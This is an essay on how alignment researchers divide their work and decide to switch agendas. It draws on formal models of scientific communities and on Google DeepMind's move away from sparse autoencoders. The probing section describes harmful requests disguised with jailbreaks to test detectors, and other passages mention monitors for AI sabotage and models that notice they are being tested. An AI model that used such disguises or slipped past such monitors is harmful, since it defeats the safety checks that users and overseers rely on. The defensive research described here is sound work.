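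A chemist who cares only that somebody succeeds would work where she can add the most, as in the earlier example of the crowded agenda. To do that, she has to know what the others are working on. If twenty such chemists notice at the same time that nobody is building models, they may all switch, which would be worse than if they had all stayed.

Selfish chemists can do better. Kitcher imagines that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that each member of the successful team is equally likely to be that person. If all twenty use X-rays, each has about a 2.2% chance of winning, while one who left to build models alone would have a 2.9% chance. Chemists therefore keep switching until sixteen use X-rays and four build models, when nobody gains by moving. This split brings about four-fifths of the improvement that the best split would, although none of the chemists cares about the field.

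Michael Strevens applied similar reasoning to the priority rule, by which scientists credit a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), he explains the rule as a way of distributing resources among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. Someone who joins a crowded programme will probably be beaten to the discovery by a colleague, so a less promising programme with fewer rivals can offer her a better chance of credit.

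Competition for credit doesn't always spread researchers across methods. If a method needs a critical mass of researchers before it has much chance of success, one researcher gains nothing by switching to it alone. Kitcher points out that a laboratory director can solve this problem by bringing a whole team along. Their move could make the method viable, even though an outsider might see only a dozen people obediently following their boss.

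Kitcher's chemists also know how many people are working on each method and how likely it is to succeed, which he admits is an idealisation. Ryan Muldoon and a co-author found that slightly weakening two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models led to qualitatively different behaviour, according to the University of Pennsylvania project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, adds that the priority rule discourages people from repeating experiments, because the second person to report a result gets little credit. This could matter a great deal in alignment, where a researcher may leave an agenda because of one experiment that nobody has repeated. The models therefore show that self-interest can lead researchers to divide themselves sensibly among methods, but not that it usually does.

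### When everyone sees the same bad result

Researchers can also abandon a good method because they share their results too quickly. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, found this in simulations of scientists who learn from one another's experiments. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the model with doctors who must choose between an old drug, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse:

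1. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug.
2. She gives a batch of patients whichever drug she thinks is better.
3. She uses Bayes' rule to update her opinion on her own results and those of the doctors she is connected to.
4. The doctors repeat this until all of them use the old drug or all of them are nearly certain that the new one is better.

Suppose the new drug is better, but the first few batches of patients happen to do badly. If every doctor sees those results, they may all go back to the old drug, and nobody will collect the data that would correct the mistake. If each doctor hears only from two neighbours, some won't see the bad batches and will keep using the new drug. The others may return to it after seeing their later results. Zollman found that communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better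 drug.

This differs from an information cascade, in which people see only what others chose. Zollman's doctors see the results and interpret them correctly. Their problem is that their choices determine what evidence they get next.

Rosenstock and colleagues found that sharing less helps only in a small part of the model's range. In Zollman's simulations, the old drug worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten doctors and batches of 1,000 patients, the advantage of limited communication fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Larger communities also benefited less from limited communication. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, the fully connected community chose correctly in 99.12% of runs, compared with 100% when each doctor had two neighbours. But limited communication took an average of 1,977 rounds,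 while full communication took 20.

Sharing less therefore helps only when a small group, small batches or nearly equal options make learning hard. Zollman accepts in a later survey, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), that the value of diversity depends on how difficult the problem is. Some alignment agendas have only a few researchers and produce few decisive experiments, so they could fall within the range where his result holds. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that these models match real communities too loosely for anyone to say which communities fall within that range.

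The more robust finding is that a community needs transient diversity, meaning that its members pursue rival options long enough to learn which is best, then converge on it. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), Zollman reports that either limited information or extreme initial beliefs can maintain this diversity, but that a community with both may never agree. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer remedies that let everyone see all the data, such as having a few stubborn or curious researchers continue with the less promising option, or requiring more data before rejecting any option.

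Kitcher gives the example of the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that the necessary forces were impossibly large. Kitcher thinks that even if du Toit was being unreasonable, geology was better off than if he had given up too.

### Copying theories that seem successful

Zollman's doctors can see whether their patients recover, but alignment researchers usually have to rely on proxy tasks. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) studies what happens when scientists copy the theories that appear to work best but can't check them against the truth.

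The researchers ran 2,301 simulations, each with between 20 and 200 artificial scientists, or agents. The agents investigated a world with some real patterns surrounded by random noise. Over 300 rounds, they carried out 2,500 experiments in total, shared data and built theories. Each theory was a small neural network meant to capture the patterns in the agent's data.

Agents with poor theories were more likely to copy from others, and they could copy just part of a theory, as a scientist might borrow one equation from a colleague's model. Louis and Dubova varied how strongly the agents preferred to copy theories that seemed successful, a tendency they call success bias. The agents could judge a theory only by how well it fit data already collected, but Louis and Dubova could also test it on new data from the simulated world to see how good it really was.

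Agents overrated their theories even when they didn't learn from each other, and the gap between apparent and actual success widened as the world became more complex. The effect of success bias depended on which theories were measured:

| Theories | Correlation between success bias and quality |
|---|---|
| Average, as judged by the agents | 0.17 |
| Average, actual quality | −0.052 |
| Worst quarter, actual quality | 0.36 |
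| Best quarter, actual quality | −0.57 |

Stronger copying made theories look better on average but barely changed their actual average quality. It improved the worst theories but harmed the best ones more.

A theory can fit the collected data by capturing a real pattern or by matching noise, which is called overfitting. The agents couldn't tell which had happened, so they copied overfitted theories along with good ones, and their theories became more alike. The typical distance between the predictions of agents studying the same part of the world was 20.74 under weak success bias and 5.45 under strong success bias. An agent with a terrible theory gained by copying even a mediocre one, but the group also lost unusual theories that might have become better than any it had.

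Better judgement didn't solve the problem. In groups with strong success bias, the ability to recognise good theories improved their worst theories about twice as much as their best. Even when these groups judged well, their best theories had a median error of 87.5, compared with 67.7 in groups without success bias. Copying the best available theory can't produce a better one. Wu (2024), in *Better than Best*, found a related effect in another model, where groups whose members copied any solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best.

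Louis and Dubova then used an optimiser to find the settings that made theories look most successful to the agents. Those settings were strong success bias and the most flexible theories, which are also the easiest to overfit. Compared with randomly chosen settings, the results ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success but only the 32nd for actual success. The settings also made influence about as unequal as citations are in five real scientific fields. That is weak evidence that real scientists behave like the agents, because citations can be unequal for many other reasons, including that older papers have had more time to collect them.

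The model leaves out a lot. All the agents in each simulation had the same success bias, held only one theory at a time and could reason only by fitting patterns to data. Louis and Dubova tried only one kind of simulated world, and they caution that the results may not apply much to real science, where nobody knows precisely the structure of the truth or the limits of scientists' theories. The correlations therefore can't be used to estimate how much copying harms alignment research.

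Whether the trade is bad also depends on the problem. Finding a way to align very powerful AI seems to depend mostly on the best idea anyone has, so losing the best theories would be harmful. Stopping every company from releasing a dangerous model depends more on the worst safety work, so copying whatever seems to work might be a good policy there.

### Convergence without fashion

Louis and Dubova's agents have no reputations, salaries or friends to influence their choices. Their copying is partly random, but the stronger their success bias, the more it depends on how well a theory seems to fit the data. Under strong success bias, their changes are therefore close to evidence-driven by the definition used here, yet the group still converges too early. Zollman's doctors can also all make the same mistake without any of these influences.

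An observer therefore can't conclude from a field's convergence that its researchers followed fashion. Variety in a field doesn't show that they followed the evidence either, because Kitcher's prize-seekers split between two methods while thinking only of the prize. The claim that alignment research has become too narrow may be important, but it is about how researchers are distributed, and it needs different evidence from a claim about why they moved. The two problems also need different remedies, since telling researchers to ignore prestige would do nothing for a group like Louis and Dubova's, which needs some members to keep working on theories that currently look worse.

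### When a small field should concentrate

Someone might reply that if alignment has few researchers and little time, the researchers should give up this diversity, all work on the best agenda, and accept the risk of being wrong.

Kitcher's model supports this in some circumstances. In the example with two methods, the first six chemists should all use X-rays, and only the seventh should start on models. More generally, everyone should use the better method unless *kN* is greater than ln(*p*₁/*p*₂). Here *k* is the responsiveness of the methods, *N* is the number of researchers, and ln(*p*₁/*p*₂) measures how much more promising the better method is.

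A deadline can reduce *k*, because each researcher gets less done before it arrives. If *k* falls in proportion to the time available, halving the time changes the best split of the twenty chemists from thirteen and seven to fifteen and five. With a quarter of the time, all twenty should use X-rays. Putting everyone on the better method also makes sense if it needs nearly the whole workforce to be viable.

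This reasoning depends heavily on how much better the leading method is. If the two methods were equally promising, the chemists should split between them however close the deadline was, as long as each additional chemist adds less than the one before. Alignment researchers who want everyone on one agenda therefore have to show that it is much more promising than its rivals. Louis and Dubova's results suggest that such comparisons become less reliable as problems become more complex.

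Kitcher's version for rival theories includes the value of acting early. If everyone works on the true theory, the community gains *u*₁, but if everyone works on the false one, it loses the same amount. If it divides and one theory clearly wins, it gains the smaller amount *u*₂. With enough people to give both theories a proper chance, dividing is better when:

*p* × *u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *u*₁

Here *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the chances that each theory is true, and *p* is the chance that the true one overcomes its problems. If *q*₁ is 0.55, *q*₂ is 0.45 and *p* is 0.50, dividing the community between the theories is better when a clear but later answer is worth more than a fifth of what the community would gain by backing the true theory from the start. If *q*₁ is 0.80 and *q*₂ is 0.20, dividing can't be better, because the later answer would have to be worth more than the early one. A deadline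 lowers the later answer's value, *u*₂, by leaving less time to use it, so it can justify concentrating on a theory with a smaller lead.

A deadline also counts against preserving diversity by restricting communication. A community that needs 1,977 rounds to agree won't agree in time if it has only 100. It would do better to share everything at once and ask a few people to keep working on the rival agenda until a date agreed in advance. An agenda with three researchers may not be able to spare even one. But Arb Research's estimate that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment alone suggests that the field as a whole could spare a few, if funders would pay for the work and the researchers had the skills to do it.

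## Questions that separate the two kinds of change

Nobody can rerun a researcher's decision with different evidence while keeping the agenda's popularity the same, so an observer has to rely on questions that someone who followed the evidence would probably answer differently from someone who followed the crowd. The table lists nine, starting with those whose answers an outsider can check most easily. Those come first because an articulate person can give convincing answers to all nine in hindsight.

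| Question | Answer that suggests evidence | Answer that suggests fashion | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did she set the standard of failure beforehand? | Yes, and the agenda missed it | The standard first appears in her announcement | The document and its date |
| Did the move follow the evidence or the attention? | She moved soon after a result, whoever else had moved | She ignored the result until a famous person moved | Dates of results, announcements and applications |
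| Does the new agenda pass the test the old one failed? | Yes, or she can say why it needs a different test | Nobody has tried | Published results |
| Is the goal the same, and has she stated the new route to it? | Same goal, with steps that could fail | The goal changed without comment | Her earlier and later writing |
| How many independent judgements lie behind the crowd? | Several people investigated separately | Most people followed one source | Citations, and what people say when asked |
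| Has she allowed for crowding? | She can name what the next person would do | She says only that the area is important | Rough headcounts, and whether the task is still open |
| Which result or argument changed her mind, and would its opposite have kept her? | A particular result, and yes | None in particular, or she would have left either way | That the result exists, but not its effect on her |
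| What would bring her back? | A finding that could realistically appear | Nothing | Whether she keeps her word, if the finding appears |
| Would she have moved if the old agenda had been popular and the new one obscure? | Yes | No | Almost nothing |

### Questions that documents and dates can answer

A researcher who writes down in advance what would count as failure commits to a reason for leaving an agenda before she knows how the work will turn out or what will be popular. The record can still mislead if she chose a standard the agenda was bound to miss, was strict only with the agenda she already wanted to leave, or wrote several standards and showed people the one that fit. The lack of a record shows little, because people can respond carefully to evidence without keeping one.

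Timing can show whether a move came after a result or after a burst of attention, but the announcement date is a poor guide. When Google DeepMind explained its interpretability team's change of direction, it described a change that had taken place over the previous year. Job applications and project start dates are usually closer to the decision.

An early date can rule out one influence. Daniel Tan moved from mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings, to what he calls prosaic interpretability. He argued that researchers in the first area often focused on validating methods instead of answering questions. He published his reasons about a year before Google DeepMind's post, so the post can't have persuaded him, and the timing is good evidence that he didn't follow that team. But the timing doesn't show which result led him to switch. In a comment on the post,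 he said he had struggled at the time to make his case concrete, beyond a general sense that the ambitious work wasn't succeeding.

Asking whether the new agenda passes the old one's test shows whether the researcher holds both to the same standard. But the choice of test may decide which agenda looks better. Google DeepMind wants people to judge attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks by how much they help with practical tasks, as they would judge its own approach. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, prefers tests of understanding. One such test replaces a model's internal activity with activity simulated from the researchers' explanation of it, and checks whether the model still performs as well. According to the essay, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of understanding devised so far. Failing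 such a test is therefore no reason to prefer one agenda to another.

Practical tests can be unfair in a different way. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that interpretability work has to compete with baselines that avoid its overhead by ignoring a model's internals. In its view, the work that survives is whatever beat those baselines, which may not be the work that produced understanding. An observer should find out who chose the test and whether either agenda was meant to pass it.

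Comparing the goals of the old and new agendas shows whether the researcher has found a better way to reach the same goal or has changed her goal. Changing goals can be sensible, but then the old agenda's failures don't explain the move. This comparison misleads when the goal is so broad, like "making AI go well", that almost any agenda serves it. It can also be unfair to curiosity-driven work. In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, Richard Ngo argued that identifying a theory of change in advance is nearly impossible for the most important breakthroughs, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. The lack of a theory of change is therefore weak evidence of fashion, especially if the researcher's earlier work didn't have one either.

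### Questions about the crowd

When many researchers favour an agenda, counting how many judged it independently tests whether their number should carry any weight. This count matters a great deal if the researcher who changed agendas relied on other people's judgement, and very little if she ran the decisive experiment herself. The count will be too high if people followed a source they don't cite, such as a conversation or an unpublished draft.

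Asking a researcher how crowded her new agenda is tests whether she considered what one more person would add. A precise answer is suspicious, because even insiders lack good figures. Google DeepMind considered whether too many people were working on ambitious reverse-engineering and found it "pretty hard to tell". The summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with Neel Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind team, lists reasons why mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular relative to other alignment research, and reasons why it still needs people. Both can be true if the field has too many people on some tasks and too few on others. A researcher who names a specific neglected task gives an outsider something to check. But she may have found that task after deciding to move, and some people choose uncrowded work because they enjoy being unusual.

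### Questions about the researcher's own mind

Asking a researcher which result changed her mind, and what she would have concluded from the opposite result, comes close to the definition of an evidence-driven pivot. The second half of the question is more useful. If she says that a method's failure showed it was a dead end, but would have said after a success that the problem was solved and no longer needed her, the result made no difference to her decision. *My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025) recommends asking whether an observation was more likely under one hypothesis than another, and not only whether a favourite hypothesis predicted it.

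People tend to name a plausible cause whether or not it influenced them, so a good answer here can be sincere but wrong. A vague answer can also be honest. Nanda says that early research often yields scattered, inconclusive evidence, so a researcher who dropped an agenda after many small disappointments may have no single result to name.

Asking a researcher what would bring her back to her old agenda tests whether she still regards it as an open question. She can name a finding that would change her mind without having to act on it unless it appears, which may never happen. Even then, she might reasonably stay with the new agenda, because she has built up skills in it and switching takes effort. Nanda warns that people who constantly switch without exploring anything properly will learn nothing.

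The question about reversed popularity is the most direct test for fashion, but its answers are the least reliable. In *Alone in a Crowd of Sheep*, Pronin, Berger and Molouki (2007) asked 44 Princeton students how susceptible they were to 16 kinds of social influence compared with the average student there. On a scale where 4 meant "the same" and lower numbers meant less susceptible, the average answer was 3.69. The gap was small but larger for undesirable influences and for those that often work unnoticed. In a thesis that set out to replicate the finding, *Do People Really Think They Are Alone In A Crowd Of Sheep?*, Plowman (2025) raises the concern that the original sample was small and came from a prestigious university.

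Pronin and colleagues found that people judge their own conformity more by their thoughts and other people's more by their behaviour. A researcher may say that she never considered an agenda's popularity, while a critic points out that she switched to it when everyone else did. Both can be sincere, and the finding is no reason to trust the critic more.

The energy studies mentioned earlier show how much people's stated reasons and behaviour can differ. In *Normative social influence is underdetected*, Californians gave protecting the environment as their most important reason for saving energy. Yet how often they said they tried to save energy correlated only 0.06 with their belief that saving it protects the environment, compared with 0.45 with their belief about how often their neighbours tried. The neighbours' influence may not last, since the advantage of the message about neighbours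 in the field experiment was no longer statistically significant a month later.

It is better to ask what the researcher did the last time a rival agenda became popular. If her own work was meeting its targets and she stuck with it, that is stronger evidence than anything she says about a hypothetical case.

### Records that make the answers checkable

A useful record combines a dated prediction of what a researcher expects to find, a stopping rule for what she will do if she doesn't find it, and a time limit for deciding. For example, she might write that her monitor should catch at least 20% more sabotage than a simple baseline by 30 June, and that otherwise she will stop work on it. She should send this to someone outside the project so that she can't quietly change the number.

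Without such a record, people have to reconstruct what they expected. Google DeepMind says its team "would certainly have predicted" that sparse autoencoders would make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract concept, such as the idea that someone is testing it. Researchers at Anthropic later found that a much simpler method worked best. Google DeepMind's claim about its team's expectations is believable, partly because it is embarrassing to make, but an outsider can't check it as they could a dated note.

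Ordinary working notes can help, even if they weren't written for outsiders. Nanda writes down goals for the coming months, weeks and days, and recommends estimating how long each step will take. He also suggests a weekly review of the researcher's progress, obstacles and confusions. A year of these notes can show doubts growing after particular experiments, or no doubts at all until a famous laboratory changed course. Researchers shouldn't have to follow every plan, and Nanda expects them to deviate a lot. The notes are most useful if they also record why.

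### Short limits and slow ideas

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising, and abandons it if nothing encouraging has turned up. The team recommends setting the period in advance and reviewing the work at the end, ideally with someone from outside the project. A researcher who still has no proxy task to validate her findings may extend the period once, for a limited time.

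The obvious objection is that such limits will end slow projects too early. Google DeepMind describes a project that might have been stopped this way, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic supervised. It began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" and went a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers then found a direction in the model's internal activity that seemed to correspond to its assistant persona. A limit of two weeks, with one two-week extension, could have ended the work too soon. The Google DeepMind team thinks looser limits can work for Lindsey's group because it has early access to new models and unusually good judgement about what to explore, but doubts that many of its own readers have both.

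Whether a short limit is sensible depends on how quickly good ideas show promise. Suppose one direction in ten is good, and a good one has a 40% chance of showing promise within two weeks and an 80% chance within eight. A researcher with 48 weeks could try 24 directions for two weeks each or six for eight weeks each. The number of good directions she should expect to find is:

Two-week limit: 24 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96

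Eight-week limit: 6 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.48

Researchers using the short limit find twice as many good directions. But if good directions have only a 5% chance of showing promise within two weeks, they find 0.12 on average, a quarter as many as with the long limit. A field that uses only short limits may never learn which situation it is in, because it abandons slow ideas before they can succeed.

David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) responded to the team's approach with the story of Galileo, who impressed Venice's senators by using his telescope to spot distant ships, then pointed it at the sky, where he had no practical reason to look. A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he hoped to settle some of the deepest questions of his time, and Bau agreed and revised the story. Galileo's example is a better argument against demanding a practical payoff than against short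 time limits, because he needed only a clear night to see something new. Prout's followers better illustrate the harm of short limits, because their explanation took a century to arrive.

Google DeepMind accepts that the objection might be right and wants part of the field to do undirected work. It replies that many researchers persist too long with unproductive ideas, though it gives no figures. It also says people can treat the limit as a check after two weeks and continue if they still have ideas or see progress. This version is much looser than one that allows a single extension, because most researchers still have ideas. To judge whether a team kept to its limit, an observer has to find out which version it adopted.

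The two-week limit applies to a direction within a project, and a team can try several approaches to the same problem before it gives up on an agenda. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thinks an agenda is promising if it could yield worthwhile results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if it looks very limited now. Someone who takes that view needs to predict some results for the early years, so that people can check the agenda's progress before the ten years are over.

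### Two researchers who move in the same month

Suppose Nadia and Felix both switch from researching debate to researching AI control in March. Nadia is switching because of the evidence and Felix because of fashion, but nobody else knows this. On 10 January, a famous laboratory announced the same move without any new experiments. On 25 February, Nadia published an experiment in which debate didn't help human judges. Both cite this experiment as their reason for switching.

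| Question | Nadia | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| Standard set beforehand? | In October she emailed colleagues that she would leave unless debate made judges at least five percentage points more accurate by the end of February | He wrote nothing down but says he always wanted to see a clear gain |
| Evidence or attention? | She moved three weeks after her result, but also two months after the laboratory's announcement | He applied for a job in control on 20 January |
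| Does control pass the same test? | She doesn't know, because control has no judges to make more accurate | He cites an experiment in which a control method beat a simple baseline |
| Same goal and a stated route? | Her goal is narrower, and she describes the route in one vague sentence | His goal is the same, and he sets out a clear five-step route |
| Independent judgements? | She didn't count them, since she relied on her own experiment | He names twelve people who moved, ten of whom cite the laboratory |
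| Crowding? | She didn't think about it | He names a useful task that nobody has taken on |
| Which result, and its opposite? | Her experiment. A gain of five points would have kept her | Nadia's experiment. A gain of five points would have kept him |
| What would bring them back? | New debate rules that give judges a gain of five points | The same, or better debaters who win when they are honest |
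| Popularity reversed? | "Probably, but I can't be sure" | "Definitely" |

Felix gives six reassuring answers and Nadia gives three, so counting them would point to the wrong person. He describes the new agenda better than she does and has thought harder about where he could be useful. Those strengths may make him good at control, but he could have worked all of this out after deciding to switch.

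His job application is much harder to explain, because he sent it five weeks before Nadia published the result he says changed his mind. Nadia may have told him about her early results over lunch in January, which would explain the timing, and an outsider can ask her whether she did.

Nadia's email is strong evidence, but not proof. It records what she planned to do if the experiment failed, but if it had succeeded while her friends were all leaving for control, she might have abandoned the plan and left too.

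### A colleague who deferred for good reasons

Grace makes the same move in March. She is new to research and has never run an experiment on debate, so she asked four people who had each tested it independently. Three advised her to leave and one to stay. If each adviser is right 60% of the time and she started with even odds, she should put the chance that leaving is right at about 69%.

Many of her answers look worse than Felix's. She never set out what would count as failure for debate, and she switched agendas after both the laboratory's announcement and Nadia's result. She can't say whether control passes the test that debate failed, and she borrowed her account of the new route from one of her advisers. When asked what changed her mind, she names three people and no experiment. But she says she would have stayed with debate if they had advised it, and her notes from the conversations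 include each person's reasons.

Her other answers are better. Her goal hasn't changed, and before she moved she asked a control team what its next member would do. She would reconsider debate if two of her three advisers changed their minds or if Nadia's experiment failed to replicate. She thinks she would have followed the same advice if control had been obscure, though she can't be any surer of this than Nadia can.

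Grace and Felix differ mainly in the judgements they relied on. Grace's advisers had each investigated debate, while ten of the twelve people on Felix's list had followed a single announcement. Evidence drove Grace's move, even though nearly all of it came from other people. Asking her for a decisive experiment would penalise her for being new, and we would learn almost nothing if we asked Nadia to count other people's judgements.

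### Weighing the answers

An answer deserves weight if someone who followed the evidence is much more or much less likely to give it than someone who followed fashion. Suppose an observer starts with even odds and thinks someone who followed the evidence is ten times as likely to have a record like Nadia's email as someone who followed fashion. The odds that she followed the evidence become 10 to 1. Even if her weaker answers together halve those odds, they are still 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%.

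Either kind of person could easily give Felix's good answers. If each answer is only 1.1 times as likely from someone who followed the evidence, all six raise the odds that he did so from even to about 1.8 to 1. If his early application is ten times as likely from someone who followed fashion, the odds fall to about 0.18 to 1, a probability of 15%. These figures are invented, and the last would need revising if Nadia remembered the lunch.

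The observer also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Nadia's statement that a gain of five points would have kept her largely repeats her email. Felix's answers about the result that moved him and the result that would bring him back overlap too, so even 1.8 to 1 probably overstates the strength of the evidence. If Nadia had never sent her email and Felix had waited until March to apply, the observer would have had to rely mostly on how well each of them explained the move, and Felix would have sounded more convincing.

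## Google DeepMind's move away from sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made two decisions in 2025 that are easy to confuse. It first lowered the priority of research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), after they did badly on a test the team had designed. In December it announced a wider change, from complete reverse-engineering to pragmatic interpretability. Outsiders could check the evidence for the first decision much more easily than the evidence for the second.

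### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents each word or word fragment it reads as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Single numbers in the list rarely mean much, because the model spreads each concept over many of them and lets concepts overlap. An SAE is meant to pull the concepts apart again, in two steps:

1. An encoder turns the activation, *x*, into a much longer list of components, *z*, nearly all of which are zero.
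2. A decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up a fixed direction, *d*, for each active component, plus a constant: *x̂* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts both steps to make this sum as small as possible:

(squared difference between *x* and *x̂*) + λ × (number of active components)

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises using many components, and λ sets the balance between them. One SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B has about 131,000 components, with roughly 114 active at a time. The SAE is not given a list of concepts to find, so researchers work out afterwards what a component stands for by looking at the text that activates it, often with a language model's help.

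Google DeepMind took up SAEs because they might give an interpretable version of any activation, which would have made much other work easier. The team spent much of 2024 on them and mostly measured how accurately an SAE rebuilt activations with a given number of components. A lower error was better, but nobody knew how low it had to be, because nobody has a list of the model's true concepts to compare with. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave just after the December announcement, Nanda said he doesn't think he learned that much in the first half of 2024.

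### The 2025 test

The team then looked for a task that people could describe without mentioning interpretability. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals later, they should already make something new possible. They chose to detect harmful intent in users' requests.

The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which multiplies every number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because this "dense" probe uses all the numbers, it can also learn accidental cues, such as punctuation, that won't hold for other prompts. A probe restricted to a few SAE components should be less able to do that, so the team predicted that SAE probes would generalise better to new kinds of harmful prompt, even if dense probes did better on familiar ones.

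They tested the prediction as follows:

1. They took harmful requests from a collection called HarmBench and harmless ones from another called Alpaca.
2. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick a model into complying. They also made some harmful-looking text harmless, for instance by asking only how many words it contained.
3. They built a separate out-of-distribution set from other collections, two jailbreaks that they had kept out of training, and two new harmless disguises, such as asking for the text in capitals. This gave them 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.
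4. They ran the prompts through the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and recorded its activations at layer 20.
5. They trained dense probes on the activations and SAE probes on between one and 50 components, then compared how well each separated harmful from harmless prompts.

The team scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. Probes using a single SAE component couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 components fitted it and were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts, but they did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the out-of-distribution set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

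Smith and colleagues then checked whether their SAEs were at fault. They had trained the SAEs on ordinary text rather than on the model's own conversations, so the SAEs might have missed concepts specific to chat. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed only about half the gap to the dense probe, and retraining them from scratch did no better. The SAEs were also losing useful information. A dense probe trained on the SAEs' reconstructed activations scored about 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts, and 0.048 lower on new kinds of prompts, than one trained on the original activations. Fine-tuning the SAEs reduced the second drop only to 0.039.

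These checks make a simple failure of execution less likely, but they don't identify what else went wrong. Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. "Harmful intent" may not be built from a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't isolate it. The SAEs may have missed some of the relevant concepts, which better training might fix. Or they may have represented the accidental cues as neatly as the real ones, so that choosing a few components gave no protection against the accidental ones. The team guessed that a mixture of these was responsible. In hindsight, they were also much less sure that an ideal SAE should have won.

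One point in favour of SAEs is that they helped the team clean its data. In an early version of the test, one of the SAE components that best distinguished the two collections seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and similar cues from the data. This presumably helped the dense probe too, since it might otherwise have learned the same cues and generalised worse. However, the team thinks it could have found the cues without an SAE.

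### Results from other tasks

One kind of harmful prompt on one model is a narrow test. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They deliberately chose conditions in which ordinary probes should struggle:

- **little data**, with as few as two training examples
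- **unbalanced classes**, with as few as 5% of the examples in one class
- **wrong labels**, with up to half of them flipped
- **shifted data**, such as prompts translated into another language

For the first two conditions, they asked whether a practitioner would benefit from having SAE probes available. They trained five standard kinds of probe, picked the one that did best on validation data and scored it on fresh test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the candidates. Choosing the probe on validation data kept them from trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happened to do well on the test. When the validation data would be misleading, such as when labels were wrong, they compared one SAE probe directly with one standard probe.

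The SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of the four conditions. With plentiful, balanced data, validation favoured an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. On eight tasks with shifted data, the standard probe generally did better. In one of these, a component that detected the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't activate on the French phrase.

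Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline can create one. SAE probes that read only the last word of a prompt beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. The figure rose to 19.6% when SAE probes could use each component's highest value anywhere in the prompt while the baselines still read only the last word. It fell to 8.7% once Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that could also use the whole prompt.

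SAEs again proved useful for inspecting data. One component helped reveal that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset were mislabeled, and it classified those sentences better than the standard probe did. Simpler methods could find the same problem, though less conveniently. Kantamneni and colleagues also warn that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and that even the true concepts might give a probe little advantage.

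Smith and colleagues cite two other kinds of failure. One study found SAEs worse than simpler methods at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model, in this case about biological weapons. Another, *AxBench*, found them worse than simple baselines at steering a model's behaviour. A later reply to the steering result, listed in *Methodological disaster zone*, claims in its title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

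### Why the team lowered the priority of SAEs

The team called its result "disheartening but not enough to pivot on". It changed course because of the wider pattern of results. A single failure wasn't very informative, since the task might suit SAEs badly, but if SAEs were a real breakthrough, it should have been easier to find tasks where they beat the baselines. The few clear successes were mostly in niche settings, such as stopping a model from producing one particular kind of code.

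This is a reasonable way to combine weak evidence, but the results weren't fully independent. Suppose each of the four negative results is 1.5 times as likely if SAEs won't transform interpretability as if they will. If the results were independent, together they would raise the odds that SAEs won't transform interpretability from even to about 5 to 1. But Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan of the Google DeepMind team worked on both probing studies, and their colleague Arthur Conmy worked on the team's probing test and the unlearning study. Both probing studies also relied mainly on the team's own SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on another company's model. If the overlap means the four results should count as only two, the odds rise to about 2.3 to 1. On the other hand, these researchers had put a great deal of work into SAEs and had good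 reason to hope for better results.

The decision was also only a partial move away from SAEs. Smith and colleagues kept them as a tool, especially for investigating a model's behaviour when nobody yet knows what to look for, and didn't tell everyone to stop working on them. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, and wanted further research to concentrate on understanding and fixing known flaws instead of improving the usual scores. Nanda later took a similar view, that SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but perform worse than simpler methods when the researcher already knows which concept to detect or change.

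### The wider pivot

The December announcement covered much more than SAEs. The team now proposed to start from a problem on the way to safe artificial general intelligence, choose a proxy task on today's models, and try the simplest methods first. Its reasons fit the three kinds of good reason for leaving an agenda described earlier, though the team doesn't group them this way.

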